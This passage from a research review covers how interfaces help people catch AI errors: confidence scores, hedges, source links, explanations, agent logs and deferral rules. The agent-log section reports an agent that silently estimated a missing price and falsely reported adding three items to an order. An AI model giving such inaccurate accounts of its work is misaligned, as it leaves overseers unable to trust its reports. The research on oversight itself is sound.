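The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They simulated a system that matches this wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two corresponded. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at picking out errors. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to give their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. Participants went along with the model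 on 82% of these questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income study, they could recognise a doubtful answer but could not supply a better one.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, all of whom could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

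| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by nearly nine points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, participants were only about as accurate as people who had no AI, and the hedges made them less willing to use the system again.

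Surprisingly, even random hedges helped. People in the first-person group got 75.7% of questions right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't. Both figures are about ten points above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models. The hedges therefore seem to have made participants more careful with all answers, including those without a hedge. It is unclear what participants did differently, since Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the three AI groups in how often they searched the internet or used the links.

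The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when it was right. At those rates, if only one answer in ten had been wrong, hedging would have lowered accuracy on hedged answers by about 2 points on average. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but they are a good reason not to add random or routine hedges to a system that is usually right.

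### Highlighted words and marked reasoning steps

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A more detailed display might help the user go straight to the error. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who had used language models but didn't work in medicine. They used the same kind of task as Kim and colleagues, with eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly.

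All participants saw the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. They could open links in each answer or use a search panel next to it. The four groups of 48 differed only in the display:

- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The model had supplied the score itself.
- For a third group, a diagram connected the main claim to the arguments for and against it. Each had its own score, again based on the model's own estimate.
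- The last group saw the answer's words on a red background that was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. Participants could hide the highlighting below a threshold of their choice.

The results were not what a designer would hope for:

| Display | Agreed with AI overall | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
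| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Highlighting low-probability words increased participants' agreement with the AI by nearly six points whether its answer was right or wrong, so their gains on right answers roughly equaled their losses on wrong ones. The unmarked words may have reassured them. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a false claim in predictable language can stay unmarked. Some participants found the highlights useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

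Scores on reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw the scores clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. Checking less did not lower their accuracy, mostly because checking had barely improved anyone's accuracy. The questions were hard to look up, and one person who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. In tasks where a quick look at the source would reveal an error, the same drop in checking could let many more errors through.

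The single score and the scores on reasoning steps both made participants less confident in their own final answers. This might be healthy caution, but there were no statistically significant differences in accuracy between the four groups.

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not try to improve the confidence scores, and such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong. Several participants noticed that the certainty shown did not match the quality of the answers. The study is therefore good evidence about existing displays but weak evidence about what a display could achieve with better scores. It also can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of design, because the displays used different kinds of score and looked nothing alike. For example, a diagram may discourage checking because it looks thorough, whatever numbers it contains.

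### Learning from errors that users have seen

People also judge a system by its past mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft Research with 577 participants in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

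Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People clearly learned from what they saw, but perhaps not enough. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had observed would value a chance to win 50 cents at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, whereas the average bid dropped by 6. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so their bids also reflected how well they expected to write them.

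Failures on simple diagrams did not put people off significantly more; the difference was only about a cent. The researchers had expected a larger effect because such failures are more surprising. Participants may have responded more to the number of errors than to the kind of task that produced them. To catch errors, users need to know which tasks are risky, because models' errors cluster.

Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did (cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*). In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions together with an AI became better at judging when to rely on it. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from it, and it misled them on 1.7%.

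Users don't get this feedback when errors are silent. The participants in the diagram study knew which attempts had failed because the researchers showed them. A clerk who accepts a misread invoice may never learn of the mistake and will then count the reading as a success. Long experience with such a system can therefore increase users' trust without improving their judgement. A designer can supply some of this feedback by showing users errors that colleagues have already found, grouped by the kind of value or document.

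### Do displays only make people more or less trusting?

A sceptic could argue from these results that displays only make people accept more or fewer answers, whether or not the answers are right. Highlighted words raised agreement with right and wrong answers equally. Hedges assigned at random improved people's accuracy when half the answers were wrong. In the largest experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot conversation, with or without an indicator such as a label, a percentage or source icons. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

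But the sceptic's account doesn't fit all the evidence, because people can respond selectively when the confidence signal is good. In the income study, showing scores increased acceptance only where the model's confidence was high. Adding well-aimed hedges to the puzzle descriptions lowered acceptance of wrong placements by about 21 points and of right ones by only 5. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which showing numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions.

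The failures seem to have two main causes. Some displays showed a signal that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so users could not have used it well however clear the design. Others gave a useful signal to people who could not come up with a better answer themselves. In most of these experiments, members of the public answered questions about medicine, trivia or a stranger's income. Someone checking an invoice can usually see the correct figure on the page, so displays may well work better for that kind of task, but none of these experiments tested it.

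### When to show a score, an instruction or nothing

A numerical score is worth showing if it has passed a test on the team's own material and if users have good reasons to respond differently to the same score. A historian counting surnames might accept a reading that is right nine times out of ten, but a pharmacist reading a dose should not. The designer can prevent some misunderstandings by explaining the number, for example "In our tests, 9 out of 10 readings with this score were correct." This wording is close to what Zhang and colleagues used, and it is harder to mistake for a statement that the system has verified the reading.

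If every user should respond in the same way, an instruction is better than a number. "Check this date against page 2" needs no interpretation and points to the evidence. An instruction can also be based on something other than the model's confidence, such as two readings that differ or a sum that doesn't add up, and it should then include that reason. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees already used confidence mainly to decide how much research to do, and one suggested putting doubtful passages in bold with a request to check them. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped programmers finish sooner. None of this directly compares an instruction with a score, but it suggests that users benefit from marks they can act on.

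Such instructions have to be rare enough for reviewers to follow. In the earlier example of 10,000 values, 80 of the 500 marked values were wrong, or about one in six. If the system had marked 5,000 values to find the same 80 errors, only one in 63 would have been wrong, and many reviewers would soon have stopped looking closely.

If a confidence score doesn't separate correct answers from errors on the task at hand, the designer should leave it out. The hedges based on the puzzle model's own uncertainty did more harm than good, and a percentage from the same source would probably have been no better. A display is also of little use when the confidence signal is reliable but the user can't judge the case any better than the system can. Such cases need someone with more knowledge or better access to the facts.

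Users may also take the absence of a warning as approval. A green tick would encourage that assumption, so the interface should reserve it for values that a person or a rule has checked.

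## Do sources, explanations and action logs make errors easier to find?

A user who sees a low confidence score may know to check the value, but still has to find the evidence. That may mean searching all of a 200-page file, whereas the check takes a few seconds if the system opens the file at the right page with the figure highlighted.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) uses a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics to explain when people engage with an AI's answer instead of just accepting it. In the framework's simplest form, checking an answer is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, outweighs the effort of checking.

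Suppose the figure from the 200-page file has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an unnoticed error would cost 50 euros. The expected loss is 1 euro. If finding the figure takes 20 minutes of work at 30 euros an hour, the check costs 10 euros, and a sensible user will skip it. If the figure is already highlighted and the check takes ten seconds, it costs about 8 cents. The slow check pays only when the chance of an error is above 20%, while the fast one pays when it is above one in 600. (This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the chance of an error has to be twice as high.)

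Few people make this calculation, and the person who does the checking is often not the one who bears the loss from an error. A clerk with a stack of files to finish may skip a check even when the possible harm to the patient or customer would justify spending 20 minutes on it. Designs that make checking easier are useful partly because they depend less on the clerk's diligence.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a project in which journalists go through American police records to extract the names of officers who used force. The records cover more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, an average of over 400 pages per case. An engineer's keyword search made the review seven times faster, but it flagged many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

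### How source links work

A source link stores each value with the file, page and position it came from. The position can be a range of characters in a text or the corners of a box on a scanned image. When the user selects the value, the interface opens the page and marks the spot. *RESIN-EDITOR* (2023), a tool for analysts who correct automatically extracted information, highlights text passages, draws boxes on images and lets the analyst open the whole document for context.

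Finding the right position in the source is the difficult part. Ordinary code can look up a value that appears word for word, but the number 12 may appear 40 times in a report, and a paraphrased answer may not appear at all. A designer can ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tested this with three models from OpenAI and Google by giving each model nothing but those sentences and repeating the question. The models gave the same answer as before in only 65%, 74% and 53% of cases. These models are several generations old, but *VisProve* (2026) still finds that models are substantially better at answering questions about a page than at locating the evidence on it.

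To find the passage an answer relies on, Lin and colleagues built a system that repeatedly removes parts of the document and asks the question again, stopping when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. The remaining passage averaged 3% to 12% of the document, depending on the dataset, and finding it cost little more than answering the original question. Eight participants rated these passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from a similarity search.

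A passage that reproduces the answer doesn't prove that the answer is right. One passage named an "involved officer" without making clear whether that officer had used force. A reviewer would still benefit from seeing it, because the ambiguity is obvious. But participants only rated how useful the passages were, and those ratings don't show whether the passages helped them catch wrong answers.

Source links also do little to expose omissions, because each link starts from a statement in the output. A doctor who opens every link in a clinical note can find a wrong dose, but not a symptom that the scribe left out.

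### Real sources that do not support the claim

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. A real reference that doesn't support the claim is harder to notice, because software can easily confirm that the paper exists, but somebody has to read it to find the problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers that three AI models had given in answers to biomedical questions. One AI judge rated 16% of them as not supporting the claim and 47% as supporting it only partially. Another AI judge rated 11% as not supporting it.

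The problem is larger in web search. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected ten models' answers to 11,200 questions and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. The sentence misrepresented its source in 30.6% of cases, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Here too, an AI judge made the assessments, but it agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

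Citing a reputable source did not guarantee accuracy. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, but 42.3% misrepresented the source. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A user who sees only the website's name would probably trust GPT-5's citations more, although they were much less faithful to their sources.

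### What happens when people see sources?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared sources with explanations, the reasons a model gives for its answer. They asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI got half of the questions wrong. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three source links, or with both.

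The last column of the table estimates participants' accuracy if the AI had been right 90% of the time and they had behaved in the same way:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Participants correct when AI was right | Participants correct when AI was wrong | Estimate for an AI that is 90% accurate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
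| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so poorer ones would probably help less.

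Because an accurate AI is usually right, explanations raise estimated overall accuracy by more than nine points even though people catch fewer of its errors. A team that measured only overall accuracy could therefore choose the display that leaves more silent errors undetected.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, although four of each person's eight questions came with links. Another 45 opened at least one link on all four. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

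Two other studies suggest that this is common. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots. The click rate did not exceed about 12% for any chatbot, yet average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half of the time and let them check its answers elsewhere. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer. Some checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

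Adding a link to every value may therefore mostly help people who would have checked anyway. For document processing, a designer could show a cropped image of the value in the original document beside the extracted value, so that the user can compare them at a glance without clicking. None of these experiments tested this design.

### Doubting, checking and relying

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to systems that give information on an organisation's behalf, such as airline chatbots and medical assistants. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often mix up in experiments. A user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error.

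The review classifies all 18 of its studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining doubt. If an experiment records only reliance, a designer can't learn from it whether people who accepted a wrong answer never suspected it or looked for the error and failed to find it. A source link may help people who already doubt an answer, but it won't necessarily lead others to doubt it.

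A general warning is the easiest way for an organisation to encourage doubt, but the evidence that it works is weak. In one trial reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. More specific information seems more promising. In another study, describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. But the reviewers found few studies of organisations' own advisors in real use, so most of this evidence comes from similar settings.

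Organisations also can't count on making customers responsible for checking a chatbot's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### When explanations help

Before chatbots became common, researchers had found evidence that explanations can fail to expose bad reasoning. Kim and colleagues cite experiments, including some by Bansal and colleagues from 2021, in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI even when it was wrong. People often don't work through the reasons. They may judge an explanation by how fluent it sounds, or take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

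In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well each answer was justified. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Some explanations did contain signs of the error. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

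Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of explanations varied between tasks. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. A second study, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the AI's answers on such puzzles.

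The third study used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each of 80 people answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six of them. The table counts a wrong AI answer as corrected only if the participant chose the right answer instead:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
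| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

When people saw the AI's explanations, they accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

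Results may differ between tasks because some explanations are harder to check than others. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to check an explanation, so readers can compare each step with the text. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to translate the words back into shapes, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. For a trivia question, the facts needed to check the explanation are not on the screen. However, the puzzle explanations Cohen and colleagues used came from an older model than the LSAT explanations, so better LSAT explanations may account for part of the difference.

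### Reviewing what an AI agent did

An AI agent's action log lists the steps it took to carry out a task, such as searching websites, applying filters and filling in forms. A user could use the log to find where the agent went wrong, but most of it is irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined logs from 96 web tasks. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only a quarter of the steps contained anything a user would need to verify the answer. The rest included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

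Ordinary source links often don't make errors easier to find. An agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit may filter the listings for students and sort them by price. A link to the website may open without those settings, so the user has to repeat the search. HANSEL picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position. A user can then see, for instance, that the agent searched in the wrong place, and correct the search on the same page. The 14 people who tested it worked faster and with less effort. But this comparison included only the tasks they completed correctly, so it doesn't show whether they missed fewer errors.

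*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online order and believed it, but the agent had added only two. An agent's account of its actions is also AI output and can contain silent errors.

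The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's log: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. The designs covered different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly.

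For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each item to the evidence. They compared this interface with the ordinary log:

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

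The averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary log. With so few participants, even the time saved in finding errors could be due to chance.

The higher confidence is worrying because it could discourage people from checking again. It may have come from the interface, which put a green tick next to each requirement the agent reported as complete, even if the report was false. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, so automatically generated lists might contain more mistakes.

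The log often contains the evidence needed to find an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Software that searches for such contradictions and shows them first might help a reviewer more than another summary of the steps, although a model doing the search could overlook the same evidence.

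### Aids to checking and aids to persuasion

An aid to checking gives the user evidence that would probably look different if the answer were wrong. An aid to persuasion makes the answer more convincing but looks much the same either way. The aquarium task shows the difference. Suppose the agent has again estimated the youth price without telling the user:

| What the interface could show | What the user would see |
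|---|---|
| A summary of the agent's steps | The same sensible plan as for a correct answer |
| A link to the aquarium's home page | A genuine source that the user still has to search |
| The ticket page with each price highlighted | Highlighted adult prices but no youth price |
| A list of the agent's assumptions | "Youth price estimated", but only if the agent reports it |

The highlighted ticket page is the most useful of these because users can see that the price is missing even if the agent's output doesn't disclose that it was estimated. The page also comes from the aquarium, so the agent's mistake can't change what is on it.

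The same feature can help users check an answer or persuade them to accept it. A source link helps with checking when it opens at the relevant passage and the user reads it. If nobody opens it, the name of a respected institution beside the answer may only persuade. Designers can find out which effect a feature has by testing it on right and wrong answers separately. If people accept more of both, as they did with explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the feature is persuading them without helping them find errors.

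## Which cases should go to a person?

Most organisations can't have a person check every case, even when each check is easy. They have to rely on *deferral*, which means passing some cases to a reviewer and accepting the system's answer on the rest. Deferring the cases on which the system is least confident often works, but some cases that the system is likely to get wrong are also hard for people.

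### Accepting above a threshold, deferring below it

C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. Under Chow's rule, the system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers. If deferring a case is a fraction c as bad as making an error, the threshold is 1 − c. For example, if deferring is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 90%.

In what researchers now call *selective prediction*, a system decides a case only if its confidence meets a threshold, and defers the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides itself. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers the error rate among the accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes the central tool as a curve of error against coverage at every threshold,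 which shows a team the error rate and coverage for any setting it might choose.

*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives four points on such a curve for a model tested on breast cancer data. The last two columns of the table follow from its figures:

| Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Errors accepted per 1,000 cases | Error rate among the newly deferred cases |
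|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 21.3% | 213 | – |
| 70% | 11.4% | 80 | 44% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 31 | 25% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 11 | 10% |

The model was wrong on about 44% of the 300 cases where it was least certain, so a reviewer of those cases would find many errors to correct. Lowering coverage from 50% to 30% sends the reviewer another 200 cases, but the model was right on about 90% of them.

Ranking the cases better lowers the whole curve. In *DEGRE*, Hong (2026) trained a small network to decide when to defer, using the average confidence of several models and how much they disagreed. Across 12 medical imaging benchmarks, this reduced the area under the curve by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard group of models.

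The curve doesn't show where to stop. That depends on what reviews and errors cost, and on how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Counting the reviewer's errors

Chow's rule treats a deferral as a fixed cost, as if the reviewer always found the right answer. A more realistic rule needs four quantities. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong about a case and q the probability that the reviewer would be wrong about it. Let E be the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Accepting the system's answer costs p × E on average. Deferring costs R + q × E, because the organisation pays for the review and the reviewer may still get the case wrong. Deferral is cheaper when

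p × E > R + q × E

or, after dividing by E,

p > R/E + q.

Suppose an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 5 euros and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. The threshold is 0.5% + 2%, so the system should defer any case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. With a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 30.5%. The system should then keep a case with a 10% chance of error, which it would have deferred to the first reviewer, because the second is more likely to get it wrong than the system is.

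*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, ignoring the cost of review, a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right.

Most of the 2.5% threshold comes from the reviewer's errors. Halving the cost of a review would lower the threshold only to 2.25%, while halving the reviewer's error rate would lower it to 1.5%. The relevant rate is the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases, which are often harder than average. A reviewer who misreads 2% of all values may misread 30% of the smudged ones.

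In the earlier example, 0.2% of the 9,000 typed values and 8.2% of the 1,000 handwritten ones were wrong. With a threshold of 2.5%, only the handwritten values should go to the reviewer:

| Policy | Reviews | Expected errors left | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Defer the handwritten values | 1,000 | 38 | 43,000 |
| Defer everything | 10,000 | 200 | 250,000 |

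Reviewing everything is the worst policy here, because a reviewer who is wrong about 2% of typed values adds more errors than the system made. This assumes that the reviewer's answer replaces the system's. If the reviewer instead sees the system's answer and changes it only for a good reason, q is the error rate of the final decision. That rate may be much lower, but it may be little better than the system's own if the reviewer tends to accept the system's answers.

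The rule also requires calibrated scores, because a 2.5% threshold means little if the system gets 20% of answers wrong when it estimates a 2.5% chance of error.

### Learning to defer

A designer can separately estimate how likely the system and the human reviewer are to be wrong about a case. The system's confidence score provides the first estimate, a second model predicts whether the reviewer would be right, and the case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, a method that trains the system to take account of the person who will receive the deferred cases.

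Mozannar and Sontag use an example to show why it can help to train the model and the deferral rule together. A reviewer classifies a large group of cases perfectly, and the model can only separate the classes with a straight line. Training the model alone fits the line to all the cases, and it probably classifies none of them well. When the two are trained together, the deferral rule can send the large group to the reviewer, and the model's line can be fitted to the other cases.

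Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Each training case includes the right answer and the reviewer's answer. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the right answer and, when the reviewer was right, to "defer" as well. Suppose that for a certain kind of case the most likely answer is right 80% of the time and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model learns to give that answer a probability of 0.80/1.95, or 0.41, and "defer" a probability of 0.95/1.95, or 0.49, so it defers.

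*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems with several reviewers, each with its own cost. The reviewers can be people or other models, so a difficult invoice might go to a stronger model, a clerk or an accountant. The paper also covers systems whose main model is already trained, as is usual when a team buys its model.

The main obstacle is getting suitable data. The method needs reviewers' answers to a broad sample of cases, including easy ones, but in normal operation reviewers see only the cases the system defers. The data may also become outdated when staff change. Mozannar and Sontag's test on chest X-rays used simulated experts, which avoids both problems.

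### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers. Suppose a model sorts documents into four types, and a team wants the set to include the right type at least 90% of the time. The team runs the model on 99 labelled documents. For each one, it subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave to the right type, so a high number means the model did badly. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers, because 90 is 90% of (99 + 1).

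If that number is 0.85, the set for a new document includes every type with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns 92% to "invoice", the set contains only that type, and the system can accept it. If the model assigns 70% to "invoice" and 20% to "receipt", the set contains both, and the system defers.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce large sets and many deferrals. It assumes that the labelled documents and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the documents was equally likely. Random draws from the same pile meet this condition, but documents from a new supplier or scanner may not.

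The 90% is also an average over all documents, so the error rate among accepted ones can be higher than 10%. Suppose 600 of 1,000 documents get a set with a single type and are accepted. The guarantee allows about 100 sets to leave out the right type, and all 100 could be among those 600, which would make 17% of the accepted answers wrong. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv's 2017 method is closer to what most teams need, because it chooses a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit with high probability. It too assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

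### Routing to people who are less accurate than the AI

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how much a person can add by answering the questions an AI is unsure about. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual search, long documents, reasoning and the detection of deception. The AI, a small model from 2025 called GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. More than 420 people recruited online also answered the questions, with at least three people per question.

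The researchers left out one set of questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and tested the routing on the remaining 952 questions. The table shows the results for one of the best methods, which used the people's majority answer only if the AI's confidence was below a threshold and the people were more confident. The right-hand column covers the test questions from a subset on which the AI was least confident.

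| | All 952 questions | 122 low-confidence questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| People alone | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| Routing by confidence | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| Perfect routing | about 78% | 53.3% |

Routing added 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most about nine points. Every version of the routing left 93% to 99% of questions to the AI.

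The AI was right far less often on the low-confidence questions, so its confidence did contain some information about its errors. But people did slightly worse than the AI on those questions. By the rule for deferral, sending all of them to people would have been a mistake even if people's time were free. The system lacked a way to identify the questions on which people would do better. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance even at identifying its own errors.

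Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help for people on the low-confidence questions. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers with explanations raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain came mostly from people adopting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

The other method split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with factual searches and long documents but failed completely on deception. There, the AI's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the speaker was being deceptive. Neither kind of help took routing beyond 69.3% on the full test set.

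The study is weak evidence about qualified reviewers, because the participants were members of the public and some of the questions were written to challenge scientists. It also had only about a 5% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, so the gain could easily be zero or somewhat larger. It does show that low confidence is a poor reason to involve a person who knows less than the system.

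### Routing to radiologists in breast screening

Breast screening is a better test because the reviewers are radiologists and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers they missed. In Germany and Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram.

In the German PRAIM study, the AI marked the examinations it rated least and most suspicious and left the uncertain ones unmarked. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that it tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the images without help, and if they saw nothing suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed them where to look again.

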